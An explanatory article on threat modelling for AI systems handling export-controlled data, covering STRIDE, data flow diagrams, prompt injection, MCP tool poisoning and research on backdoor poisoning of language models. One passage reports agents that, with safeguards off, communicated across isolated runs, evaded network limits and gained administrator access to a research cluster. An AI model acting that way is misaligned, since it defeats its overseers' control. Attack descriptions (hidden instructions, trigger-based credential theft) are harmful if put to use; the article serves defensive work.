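# Threat modelling for AI systems that handle export-controlled technology

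## What is threat modelling, and what makes an AI system export-sensitive?

Threat modelling means analysing a description of a system to find what can go wrong with its security and decide what to do about it. The description can be as rough as a whiteboard sketch, and the system need not exist yet. Most of the benefit comes early, because a drawing is easier to change than finished software that other software depends on.

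Companies have used threat modelling on ordinary software since the late 1990s. A system that contains a machine-learning model and handles export-controlled technology, which a government restricts people from sharing with foreigners, carries two further risks. An attacker can reach the model through the data it learns from or reads, and a leak can put the company in breach of the law as well as cost it money.

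Most people can already do a simple version of threat modelling. Adam Shostack's *Threat Modeling: What, Why, and How?* (2017) uses the example of a house. Someone who has never seen the house still knows that it has doors, locks and windows, and can start asking how a burglar would get past them.

### The four questions

Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, is best known for the Four Question Framework. Shostack + Associates, in *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling*, describes it as the basis of most modern approaches. That is a company talking about its founder's work, though the practitioners behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto use the questions too, with a slight change to the last one. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains what each is for:

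1. *What are we working on?* The team describes the system, or only the part it is changing at the moment. A data flow diagram is the usual form, but other drawings serve too.
2. *What can go wrong?* The team looks for threats. The wording avoids jargon on purpose, so that an executive and an engineer can both answer.
3. *What are we going to do about it?* Each threat gets a decision: make the attack harder, remove the feature that allows it, pass the risk to someone else, or accept it. Carrying out the decision is separate work, which goes onto the team's task list like any other bug.
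4. *Did we do a good job?* This began as a mechanical check (is there a diagram, did the team find threats, did it fix them) and grew to include whether the people involved would do it again.

The wording of the questions changed over several years. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) described four steps: diagramming, listing threats, mitigation and validation. The questions first appeared in Shostack's 2014 textbook, *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*, beginning with "What are you building?" Shostack later dropped "you" because it sounds like a consultant talking to a client, and "building" because it encourages a team to go back over the whole product, including finished parts that are expensive to change. Shostack bases these changes on experience in consulting and teaching, and offers no measurements to support them. Dropping "building" does seem sensible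 for AI systems, because the model often comes from a supplier and the team builds very little of it.

A second edition of the textbook, with the new subtitle *Designing for Security in an AI World*, is due on 2 February 2027. According to Shostack's announcement, *Threat Modeling: A Second Edition*, roughly half of it is new or substantially rewritten. It adds two chapters on large language models and one on boundaries, which students kept finding hard. The table of contents in Shostack + Associates' *Supplemental materials for Threat Modeling* now follows the questions, with parts called "What Are We Working On?" and "What Can Go Wrong?", so the questions have outlasted many of the techniques once used to answer them. Writing for the same company in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, Dandy argues that the questions suit a downloaded AI model as well as a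 web application, but concedes that the model's boundaries are fuzzier and the attacks on it are new. For that reason, the company now offers PHANTOM-B, a separate list of threats to language models.

### Diagrams, boundaries and the attack surface

Data flow diagrams are older than threat modelling. O'Reilly's *Modeling Systems* traces them to the structured analysis methods of the 1970s. They have four kinds of element:

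- External entities are people and systems outside the team's control, and appear as rectangles.
- Processes are running code, and appear as circles.
- Data stores hold data at rest, such as files and databases, and appear as two parallel lines.
- Data flows are the arrows that connect the rest.

Shostack wrote in 2008 that Microsoft chose this kind of diagram because it is easy to understand and because many attacks involve data moving through a system. A typical diagram had between 10 and 150 elements.

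Microsoft added the trust boundary for security work. It is a line, usually dotted, that marks where data or control passes between parties that the team trusts to different degrees. In his textbook, Shostack recommends drawing one wherever different people control different things, for example between two user accounts, at a network interface, or between two organisations. But Hernan, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *Threat Modeling: Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, call boundaries perhaps the most subjective element, because trust depends on its purpose, and a good dentist may be a bad mechanic.

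The same difficulty has a technical form, which Shostack listed in 2008 as an open research problem. Software checks incoming data for a particular property, such as whether a message follows the email format. Data that passes the check can be trusted only for that purpose, but the diagram has no good way to record what the purpose was. This is more worrying with machine learning, because a well-formed document can still damage a model that processes it.

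Hernan and colleagues also give rules for spotting a bad diagram. Every data store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads from it. Data moves only through a process, so a diagram should not show it going directly from a person to a disk. Their example is a system that collects accounting files from a sales force and analyses them on a server. The first draft of the diagram showed a database that nobody read, because the customer had never mentioned any readers. Even if a designer considers the readers out of scope, the analysis has to include them to establish who might see the data.

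The attack surface is all the points where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. Shostack's textbook uses the analogy of a ship attacked by a submarine. The hull is the attack surface, and the ship exposes more of it from the side than from the bow. The watertight bulkheads and the captain's safe are trust boundaries further in. Attack surfaces and trust boundaries are similar enough that many people use the terms interchangeably. The book defines an attack surface as a trust boundary together with a direction from which an attack could come.

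### STRIDE and attack trees

A team that asks only "What can go wrong?" will list whatever its members happen to remember that day. STRIDE makes the search more systematic by giving the team six threats to consider. It began at Microsoft with an internal paper dated 1 April 1999, *The threats to our products* (Kohnfelder and Garg, 1999), which distinguishes three terms that people use interchangeably in everyday speech. A threat is anything that could happen, through malice or accident, with a bad effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw.

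In *20 Years of STRIDE*, Shostack calls Kohnfelder and Garg's paper revolutionary, although the public could not read it for more than a decade. It gave product teams a way to reach their own conclusions, while other security papers of the time, including Shostack's own, passed on the conclusions of experts.

| Threat | What happens | Property it violates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Someone or something pretends to be another user or system | Authentication |
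| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity |
| Repudiation | Someone denies an action and no record can settle the matter | Non-repudiation |
| Information disclosure | Information reaches someone who should not have it | Confidentiality |
| Denial of service | Someone crashes a service or uses up what it needs to run | Availability |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone does a thing they have no permission to do | Authorisation |

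The pairing of threats with properties comes from Hernan and colleagues, who also chart which threats to look for in each type of diagram element. A process can be subject to all six. Data flows and data stores are open to tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, and external entities are open to spoofing and repudiation. The team goes through its diagram element by element and asks about each threat the chart lists for that element.

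Shostack explained in 2008 that the chart derives from two Microsoft colleagues' unpublished analysis of recorded security flaws, and that it concentrates on the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates. He did not claim that it would suit everyone. Because the chart summarises what tended to go wrong with conventional software in the early 2000s, testing is needed to establish whether it also covers attackers who manipulate an AI model's training data.

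Hernan and colleagues acknowledge another weakness of analysing a system element by element. Components that each resist a threat may still be vulnerable to it when they work together. Many threats appear only when someone joins two systems and breaks an assumption behind one of them, for instance that nobody would connect it to the internet.

Attack trees start with an attacker's goal and work back to the steps that would achieve it. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses the example of a safe. The root of the tree is "open the safe", and the branches below it are ways to do so, such as picking the lock, cutting the safe open or learning the combination. These alternatives form an OR node. Steps that the attacker must all complete form an AND node. For example, to overhear the combination, the attacker must both listen in and get the owner to say it.

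Once each step at the bottom of the tree has a cost, an analyst can calculate the cost of the goal. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest child, and an AND node costs the sum of its children. In Schneier's example, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises by $60,000 to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises by only $40,000, to $60,000, because hiring thugs to threaten the person is now cheaper than the bribe.

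Shostack + Associates now marks attack trees as deprecated because making them takes substantial security expertise, and the second edition of the textbook moves their chapter to its website. That chapter, Shostack's *Attack Trees* (2014), warned that trees for general use are hard to create even for experts. Attack trees are probably still useful when the attacker's goal is obvious in advance, such as obtaining one particular set of drawings.

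### The four questions on a system without AI

For example, a machine shop might let customers upload drawings of the parts they want. What is the team working on? Customers send files through a web page, a program on the shop's server puts them in a file store, and staff open them from there. The team's diagram therefore shows two external entities (customers and staff), one process (the program), one data store and the flows between them, with a trust boundary where the internet meets the server. What can go wrong? An outsider with a stolen password can pose as a customer (spoofing). Someone can overwrite another customer's drawing (tampering), or order a part and later deny having sent the file (repudiation). A guessable web address may expose a competitor's designs (information disclosure), many huge files can fill the disk (denial of service), and a file that contains a program may run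 with the server's rights (elevation of privilege). What is the team going to do about it? The standard remedies, most of which Shostack lists, are a second login factor, permissions on every file, a secure log, size quotas and checks on what an upload contains. The shop might accept the risk that a determined attacker could take the page offline for an afternoon. Did the team do a good job? It compares the diagram with the running system, tries each attack, and may discover that a copy of every drawing goes to an outside backup company missing from the diagram.

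### Machine-learning terms

In that service, the server stores a drawing and returns it unchanged. A machine-learning model's behaviour, however, comes from examples. If the shop wants software that picks out cracked parts from photographs, the team collects training data, here thousands of photographs of finished parts, and labels each one "cracked" or "sound". Nobody writes rules for what a crack looks like.

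Training then sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a loop in which the system makes a prediction for each example in a batch and compares it with the label; the difference is called the loss. The system then adds up the losses, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the total, and adjusts each one slightly in that direction. A multiplier called the learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. After many rounds, the weights hold what the model has learned, so anyone who copies them has, for most purposes, copied the model.

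In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), published by the US standards agency NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues call this supervised learning because the examples are labelled. The crack detector does classification, since it chooses from a fixed set of categories. Vassilev and colleagues also distinguish the training stage from the deployment stage, when the finished model processes new data. This processing is called inference, and it normally does not change the weights.

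A language model processes text and can write it. Its first and largest round of training, called pre-training, needs no human labels because the model learns by predicting the rest of a text from part of it, over an enormous body of writing. Few organisations pre-train their own models. Many fine-tune a pre-trained model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples from their own field.

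Others leave the weights alone and use retrieval, in which the system looks up relevant passages in a store of documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. As Vassilev and colleagues note, this lets the owner change what the system knows without retraining it. A document in the store is also easy to find and delete, whereas what a model learned from a document during fine-tuning is hard to locate in the weights and remove. Where the model runs also matters, because if the shop calls a supplier's language model over the internet, every question and retrieved passage crosses a trust boundary between two organisations.

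### Export-sensitive systems

An AI system is export-sensitive if it holds, has learned from, or can produce controlled technical data, meaning information whose release to foreign persons may need a licence. In US law, a foreign person is, broadly, any foreign organisation or anyone who is not a citizen, permanent resident or protected person. The machine shop could end up with an export-sensitive system unintentionally. If some of its customers' drawings show controlled parts, a chatbot that retrieves from the file store holds controlled technical data, and a model that the shop fine-tunes on the drawings has learned from such data. Either might repeat a controlled dimension or process step to whoever asks. An answer can count as an export even if the person asking is a well-meaning foreign colleague at the next desk.

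## How does a machine-learning component change the attack surface?

To change how the machine shop's upload service behaves, an attacker has to change its code or settings. An attacker can also change a machine-learning model's behaviour through its data, so the attack surface extends to suppliers, customers and websites that an ordinary diagram would leave out.

### The diagram of a system that trains and serves a model

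Suppose the shop trains a model on material from its customers, public websites and a photo agency. The diagram shows these sources as external entities. A collection program gathers the material and passes it to a labelling process, where a contractor's staff label each example. The labelled examples go into a data store, the training dataset. Training code reads the dataset and writes the weights to another store. The inference service, a process, loads the weights, takes a user's photograph or question and returns an answer. If the model is a language model, the service may also fetch passages from a retrieval store and call connected tools, such as a program that sends email. Users' corrections and ratings go back into the dataset for the next round of training.

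All of these are ordinary diagram elements. Data flow diagrams can show language models without being extended, as Shostack (2026) notes in *PHANTOM-B*, the white paper behind the threat list of that name.

### What an attacker can put in and take out

A bad record in ordinary software misleads whoever opens it, but a bad training example can affect every later answer a model gives. Anyone who publishes material where the collection program will find it can therefore influence the system without breaking in. Placing or altering training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants is called poisoning. Three sketches in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Five Threat Model Diagrams for Machine Learning* differ mainly in where the training data comes from. One shows Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began repeating racist messages after Twitter users sent them to it. The sketch is simplified,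 since Microsoft did not retrain Tay after every tweet, but it shows that no process checked the quality of the incoming data.

A person who labels training data can change what the model learns without altering the data. For example, a labeller who marks photographs of cracked parts as sound trains the detector to pass those parts. NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, treats control of the labels separately from control of the data because some attackers don't need to control the labels. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies altered examples and honest staff label them.

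The stored dataset is a target too. Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system* analyses Husky AI, a small classifier that recognises pictures of huskies. An attacker could alter its training images, or the test images used to decide whether the model is good enough to release. One possible remedy is to record a hash of each image, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. A thief who reaches the dataset gets all the model's training data in one place.

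Training code usually relies on third-party libraries. According to NIST, an attacker who controls the code, perhaps through one of those libraries, can plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The malicious code doesn't have to remain after training, because its effect stays in the weights. In a supply-chain attack on ordinary software, the malicious code normally has to stay in the product to do any harm.

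Reviewers can compare two versions of a program line by line, but when they compare two sets of weights, they can see that numbers have changed and learn little about the effect. Attackers may also want a copy of the weights. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarises a RAND report that lists 38 ways to steal them, in nine categories. Some are conventional, such as running unauthorised code or using stolen credentials. The Husky AI analysis accepted the risk of theft because its author would have published the weights if not for GitHub's upload limit. A company whose weights might contain controlled technical data could hardly accept that risk.

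Anyone with a customer's level of access can attack the inference service without exploiting a bug. They can attempt evasion, altering an input at the time of use so that the model produces a wrong output, or send inputs that take an unusual amount of computing to process. With enough answers from the model, they can also build a copy of it (model extraction) or work out whether a particular record was in the training data. These attacks fit awkwardly into STRIDE. For example, Embrace The Red classifies altered images as spoofing in the main analysis and as tampering in the appendix.

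A retrieval store can expose a language model to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as a document or web page. The store can also leak information if the service searches it with its own permissions and gives users passages they could not have opened directly.

An agent is a language model that chooses and runs tools to complete a task, so a bad output can become an action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) observes that an agent typically has access to every connected tool, whether or not the task needs it. An attacker who can influence the agent's input may therefore be able to use its email account or file access.

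If a system trains on user feedback, any user can supply training data. Husky AI does not learn from uploads, so its threat model lists mislabelled uploads for completeness and marks the threat as not applicable. Keeping user feedback out of training is an easy defence if the team can do without it.

### Trust boundaries move towards the data

A team building ordinary software can concentrate on the boundary where requests arrive. A team that trains a model also needs boundaries around each data supplier, the labelling contractor and any library the training code uses. Many of those parties have never had a security agreement with the team, and some do not know they supply it.

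The RAND study *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues, 2026) breaks generative AI systems down by component and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. It rates training data as the greatest overall risk, because a weakness planted there persists and spreads to every deployment of the model. Many of the 31 classes can be only partly patched. A weakness that comes from how a model learns may survive into the next version, unlike a faulty line of code, which a programmer can correct.

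### Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data

Prompt injection is usually compared with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text separately so that the database never treats the text as a command. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that language models have no equivalent protection. A model receives the developer's instructions and the outside text as one sequence and predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, the candidate can hide an instruction in the CV to approve them.

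David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. Conventional programs can be fixed to prevent this, but David C thinks teams using a language model can only make it less likely and less damaging. Shostack likewise calls prompt injection currently unsolvable.

A team can draw a trust boundary between its own instructions and a retrieved document, but nothing inside the model enforces it. Ordinary code can enforce a boundary where the model's output reaches a tool, so a boundary is more useful there.

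### A test that passes once proves less

Language models usually choose each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most likely option. However, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) cites earlier work on code generation showing that temperature zero does not guarantee the same output twice. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment in which models received identical prompts many times. At temperature zero, about 5.5% of the answers failed the experiment's checks, and the rate rose with temperature.

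If a system fails each test independently with probability *p*, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5.5%, it passes a single test 94.5% of the time and ten in a row 57% of the time. A team would need to run 53 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Failure rates vary between prompts, so these figures are a rough guide, but passing one test is weak evidence that a defence against prompt injection works.

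An agent's runs are even harder to repeat because they involve many steps. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of language-model tools for security testing, puts an upper bound on the chance that two runs match. If a run contains *L* random choices, and each has at most probability *κ* of coming out the same way twice, two runs match throughout with probability at most *κᴸ*. With *κ* at 0.99, the bound is 37% for 100 choices and under 1% for 500. The paper recommends moving decisions from the model to fixed rules, which reduces *L*.

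Repeatable output would help with debugging but would not stop an attacker. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out, a model that always gives the same answer to the same input can still do something forbidden when an attacker changes the input.

### Training, operating or calling a model

How much of the diagram a team can defend depends on where the model comes from. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes three ways of running a language model. An organisation can train its own, operate one that somebody else trained (for instance with weights downloaded from Hugging Face, a public library of models), or call a supplier's model over an API, which means sending each request to the supplier's servers. Applied to the elements above, this gives roughly the following division of control:

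| Element | Train | Operate | Call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data sources, labelling, stored dataset | Yes, apart from outside suppliers | No | No |
| Training code | Yes, apart from libraries | No | No |
| Weights | Yes | Can guard its copy, but did not make it | No |
| Inference service | Yes | Yes | Only its own front end |
| Retrieval store | Yes | Yes | Yes, but passages leave with each call |
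| Connected tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the supplier runs them |
| User feedback | Yes | Yes, if it fine-tunes | Depends on the supplier's terms |

A team that fine-tunes a downloaded model controls the fine-tuning data and code, but not the pre-training. According to Shostack + Friends Blog, an organisation that operates a model for customers has to provide its own safety tools, while anyone calling the model has to worry about what information each call discloses.

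A team that calls a supplier's model no longer handles most of the training elements itself, but the threats to them remain. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, has listed 81 risks of language models. McGraw, who presented the list, places 23 of them inside the "black box" that the supplier controls. A caller can do little about these except choose a different supplier. Similarly, Shostack says that callers cannot change the training data but can consider it when they select a model.

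### Threats to a model and threats made with one

People use "AI threats" to mean either attacks on a model or attacks that use one. Two sketches on the Shostack + Friends Blog separate these meanings. In one, the threats target the machine-learning tool and include prompt injection and model theft. In the other, an attacker uses the tool to write a phishing email to a victim, who replies. The distinction changes which elements matter. An attacker who wants to train a model needs a dataset of successful attacks, while one who calls a supplier's model has to get past the supplier's safety tools.

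A machine-learning model can be both a target and a source of attacks. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), an analysis for the security company NCC Group, treats models as assets, controls and threat actors. For example, an attacker could target a shop's chatbot by hiding an instruction in a web page. If the chatbot follows the instruction and emails a customer's drawing to a stranger, it has become the source of the threat.

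A machine-learning component can cause a security breach without an outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI was training and evaluating agents with some safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service for downloading software packages to communicate between supposedly isolated runs and to get around network restrictions. They then compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

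### Agents and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. An MCP server offers tools and describes each one in words. A client, running inside a host application such as a chatbot, passes these descriptions to the language model, which selects a tool. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied STRIDE to this arrangement and listed 57 threats across five components.

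| Component | Threats | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host and client | 10 | A configuration file hidden in a code project connects to an attacker's server |
| Language model | 13 | Prompt injection |
| MCP server | 19 | A trusted server turns malicious after an update |
| External data stores and tools | 10 | Malicious instructions in a tool's description |
| Authorisation server | 5 | Theft of access tokens |

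Tampering accounts for 22 of the threats and information disclosure for 16. Only one, inadequate logging on the server, is a repudiation threat. Huang and colleagues took many of the threats from existing lists and sorted them into STRIDE categories. Their result therefore shows that STRIDE can classify these threats, but not that a team using it would have found them.

Huang and colleagues scored each threat out of 50 by adding ratings for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Prompt injection scored 50, and tool poisoning, which hides instructions in a tool's description, scored 46.5. Poisoned training data scored only 25, although Alhajjar and colleagues at RAND put training data first. The scores rest largely on judgement, and the two studies differ in scope. Huang and colleagues consider people who connect a finished model to tools, while the RAND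 study also covers how the model was developed.

Tool poisoning works even when the user does nothing unusual. The client fetches tool descriptions when it connects, so a malicious description is already in the model's context when the user makes an innocent request. Huang and colleagues tested seven clients, six of them with the same model, and found that five did not check descriptions before passing them to the model. Some clients ask the user to approve each action, but stolen credentials can be out of view in the approval window unless the user scrolls sideways. Outcomes differed between clients that used the same model, so the software around a model affects its security.

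### How much of this is new?

In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Novack says some security practitioners see nothing new in AI while others want entirely new methods. Novack, who teaches the subject for Shostack's company, thinks the truth is somewhere in between.

Microsoft's 2026 guidance, *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, emphasises what is new about AI risks. Generative AI breaks two assumptions of older threat modelling, that software behaves predictably and that it treats untrusted input as data. Tools and memory also let a failure in one component spread quickly to others. Microsoft therefore recommends treating prompt assembly, which combines instructions, retrieved passages and stored memory, as a security boundary in its own right. It also recommends considering harm that involves no attacker, such as when users trust a wrong answer. It warns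 against dismissing rare failures, because behaviour that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global service.

Microsoft overstates some of the differences between traditional and AI threat modelling. Its guidance says that traditional threat modelling assumes teams can mitigate risks completely, but accepting a risk has long been a standard answer to Shostack's third question. Microsoft also calls AI behaviour "adaptive and evolving", although inference normally leaves a model's weights unchanged.

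Others think that most AI security is ordinary security. A consultant at the security-testing firm SpecterOps says in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (2026) that "the real attack surface is everything around" the model, such as accounts, access tokens and permissions. The CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, seems to support this view. Maugeri's *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (2025) used AI agents to classify about 128,000 entries from the list. About 1.57% concerned AI, and two-thirds of those were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain.

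However, that count probably understates attacks on models. NVIDIA argues that the catalogue is for discrete, fixable weaknesses, and that susceptibility to poisoning or extraction is a property of machine learning in general. If cataloguers follow that rule, the most distinctive AI threats will rarely be listed, even if they are common.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, makes a better case for the ordinary view. It traces eleven real attacks on agents to violations of established security principles, and all eleven involved information flowing where it should not. In one, an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys and send them out through the address lookup that the `ping` command performs. Claude Code required human approval for many network commands, but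 its developers had mistakenly exempted `ping`. The remedy, which is decades old, is to treat the model as untrusted and have separate software check every action against a fixed policy.

The paper concedes that the old principles are hard to apply to agents. A developer can list the permissions a phone app needs because the app does a fixed job, but an agent is given its task in everyday language, and the task may change along the way. Sensitive information is also hard to track. A language model mixes everything it reads, so a cautious system has to give each output the restrictions of every input, and soon everything is restricted.

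All eleven attacks also took place while an agent was in use, and none relied on poisoned training data. Checking actions against a policy would do little to stop poisoning. A crack detector that passes a faulty part because of poisoned examples has taken no forbidden action, since it is allowed to pass parts.

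## How can an attacker steer a model through its data?

Data manipulation means any attack that changes a model's behaviour through the data it learns from or reads. It covers poisoning, evasion and indirect prompt injection. To judge how serious an attack is, a defender has to work out which data the attacker must control, how much they must know about the model, and what they can achieve.

### Poisoning is a problem with two levels

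An attacker who poisons a model doesn't set its weights. The owner's training code does that, and the attacker can only influence some of the data it uses. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, write this as one optimisation problem inside another. In slightly simplified notation:

Choose *δ* from *Δ* to maximise *L*(*V*, *θ′*),

where *θ′* is the *θ* that minimises *T*(*D* ∪ *P*(*δ*), *θ*).

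The second line is ordinary training, and the first is the attacker's choice. The symbols mean the following:

- *D* is the clean training data. *P*(*δ*) is the attacker's set of examples after the attacker has made the changes *δ*, and ∪ means that the owner trains on both sets together.
- *Δ* is the set of changes the attacker is able to make, for example "up to 200 photographs, altered too slightly for a person to notice".
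- *θ* stands for the model's weights, *T* for the loss that training reduces, and *θ′* for the weights that training arrives at.
- *V* is a set of clean inputs on which the attacker judges the result, and *L* is the model's loss on them. A high *L* means many wrong answers.

The problem is hard to solve exactly because the attacker has to work out how training would respond to each change in the data. Training also works against the attacker, since it reduces the loss on data much like *V* while the attacker tries to raise it. Cinà and colleagues report that exact methods need too much computing for large neural networks. Attackers can instead prepare the poison against a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. They can also skip the optimisation and write poisoned examples directly, as researchers did in all the language-model experiments below. The difficulty of the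 mathematics is therefore not a good reason to dismiss poisoning. For a threat model, the useful part of the formula is *Δ*, because defining it requires the team to write down what each outsider could change.

### Degrading the whole model, chosen inputs and backdoors

The formula above describes an attack meant to make the whole model less accurate. The simplest method is to flip labels, but the attacker must control the labels and often a large share of the data. Clean-label versions exist, but Cinà and colleagues note that the attacker has to alter a high fraction of the training set. They consider it an open question whether such attacks can seriously damage deep neural networks in practice.

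The owner usually notices this kind of attack because accuracy drops, but it is harder to spot in a system that keeps retraining on its own operating data. NIST describes software that detects attacks on an industrial plant and retrains regularly as the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining can teach the detector to ignore a real attack later.

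In an attack on chosen inputs, the attacker wants wrong answers on a small target set, *Vₜ*, and normal behaviour everywhere else. The attacker now tries to minimise *L*(*V*, *θ′*) + *L*(*Vₜ*, *θ′*), where the second term treats the attacker's preferred answers as correct. An attacker who controls the labels can do this easily by adding a few examples that resemble the target and carry the wrong label. An attacker who doesn't control them can alter a correctly labelled example until the model's internal representation of it nearly matches the target's. A person checking the data sees a sound part labelled "sound", but the trained model also classifies one particular cracked part as sound. According to Cinà and colleagues, this works less well when the attacker doesn't know the details of the model.

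For a backdoor, the attacker minimises the same sum but adds a trigger to every input in *Vₜ*. In the first published example, from 2017, researchers put a small patch on some training images and changed their labels. After training, the model gave the attacker's answer for any image with the patch. Clean-label backdoors are also possible, but NIST says they typically need more poisoned examples.

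| Attack | What the attacker wants | Control of labels | Control of later inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the whole model | Wrong answers in general | Usual; without it, the attacker must alter far more data | Not needed |
| On chosen inputs | Wrong answers on a few inputs | Makes it easy; without it, the attacker needs to know more about the model | Not needed |
| Backdoor | A chosen behaviour whenever the trigger is present | Usual; without it, the attacker needs more examples | Needed, unless the trigger occurs naturally |

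Whether an attacker controls the labels matters less for language models. Pre-training uses no separate labels, so anyone who writes a document in the training data controls both the example and the "right answer". In fine-tuning, the person who writes the sample answers has the same control.

### How many poisoned documents does it take?

Earlier research on poisoned pre-training assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by pre-training 72 language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Models of each size were trained on a standard amount of text, about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per parameter. Other versions of the two smaller sizes were trained on half or double that amount.

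The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained every combination three times. The backdoor was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. It worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the standard training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

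Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained one of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack.

This matters for a threat model because an attacker who needed a fixed percentage of the training data would have to supply more documents as the dataset grew. Controlling 0.1% of the largest model's training text, a share that an earlier study assumed, would take about 155,000 documents of the length Souly and colleagues used, which a team could reasonably call unrealistic. But almost anyone can publish 250 documents, and a labelling contractor or a busy customer of the machine shop could easily supply a few hundred examples. Collecting more data doesn't dilute the threat, and it gives attackers more places to put their documents.

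The experiment was limited because gibberish is easy to plant and measure, and even the largest model was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues found that more clean pre-training slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors survive post-training, the later stages that turn a pre-trained model into an assistant, and they left open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned data.

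Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since answered part of this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pre-trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent. The planted behaviour was to issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was a folder path containing a particular company's name, which could easily appear on that company's computers.

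With this trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The figure was 51.9% for the mid-sized model and 13.1% for the smallest. The agents almost never issued the command without the trigger, and the poisoned models scored within a point of unpoisoned ones on general benchmarks. Some attacks succeeded with only 0.0005% of the text poisoned, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues.

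NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training data and later inputs. When the trigger is a folder path, the attacker does not need to control later inputs, because the victim's own machine supplies the path.

The number of examples needed seems to vary with the behaviour and the stage of training. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) studied a dishonest publisher who fine-tunes an agent to steal the user's credentials once the system date reaches a chosen year. In 161 training runs, the attack never succeeded with fewer than about 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. So 250 is not a safe limit to use in a threat model, though in all three studies a single supplier could provide enough poisoned examples.

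Later clean training disables some backdoors. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a backdoor planted during fine-tuning stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. After the same kind of training, the success rate of Hu and colleagues' attack fell only from 92.0% to 91.3%. One plausible reason is that the first backdoor affected how the model refuses harmful requests, which preference training targets directly, while the second affected commands, which the preference data didn't cover.

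Using a larger model probably does not protect against data poisoning. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compares 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and reports that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from poisoned data.

### Clean data can make poison stronger

The strength of a poisoning attack can depend on the percentage of training examples that are poisoned, not just the number. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack in which 2,000 poisoned examples mixed with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 mixed with 6,000.

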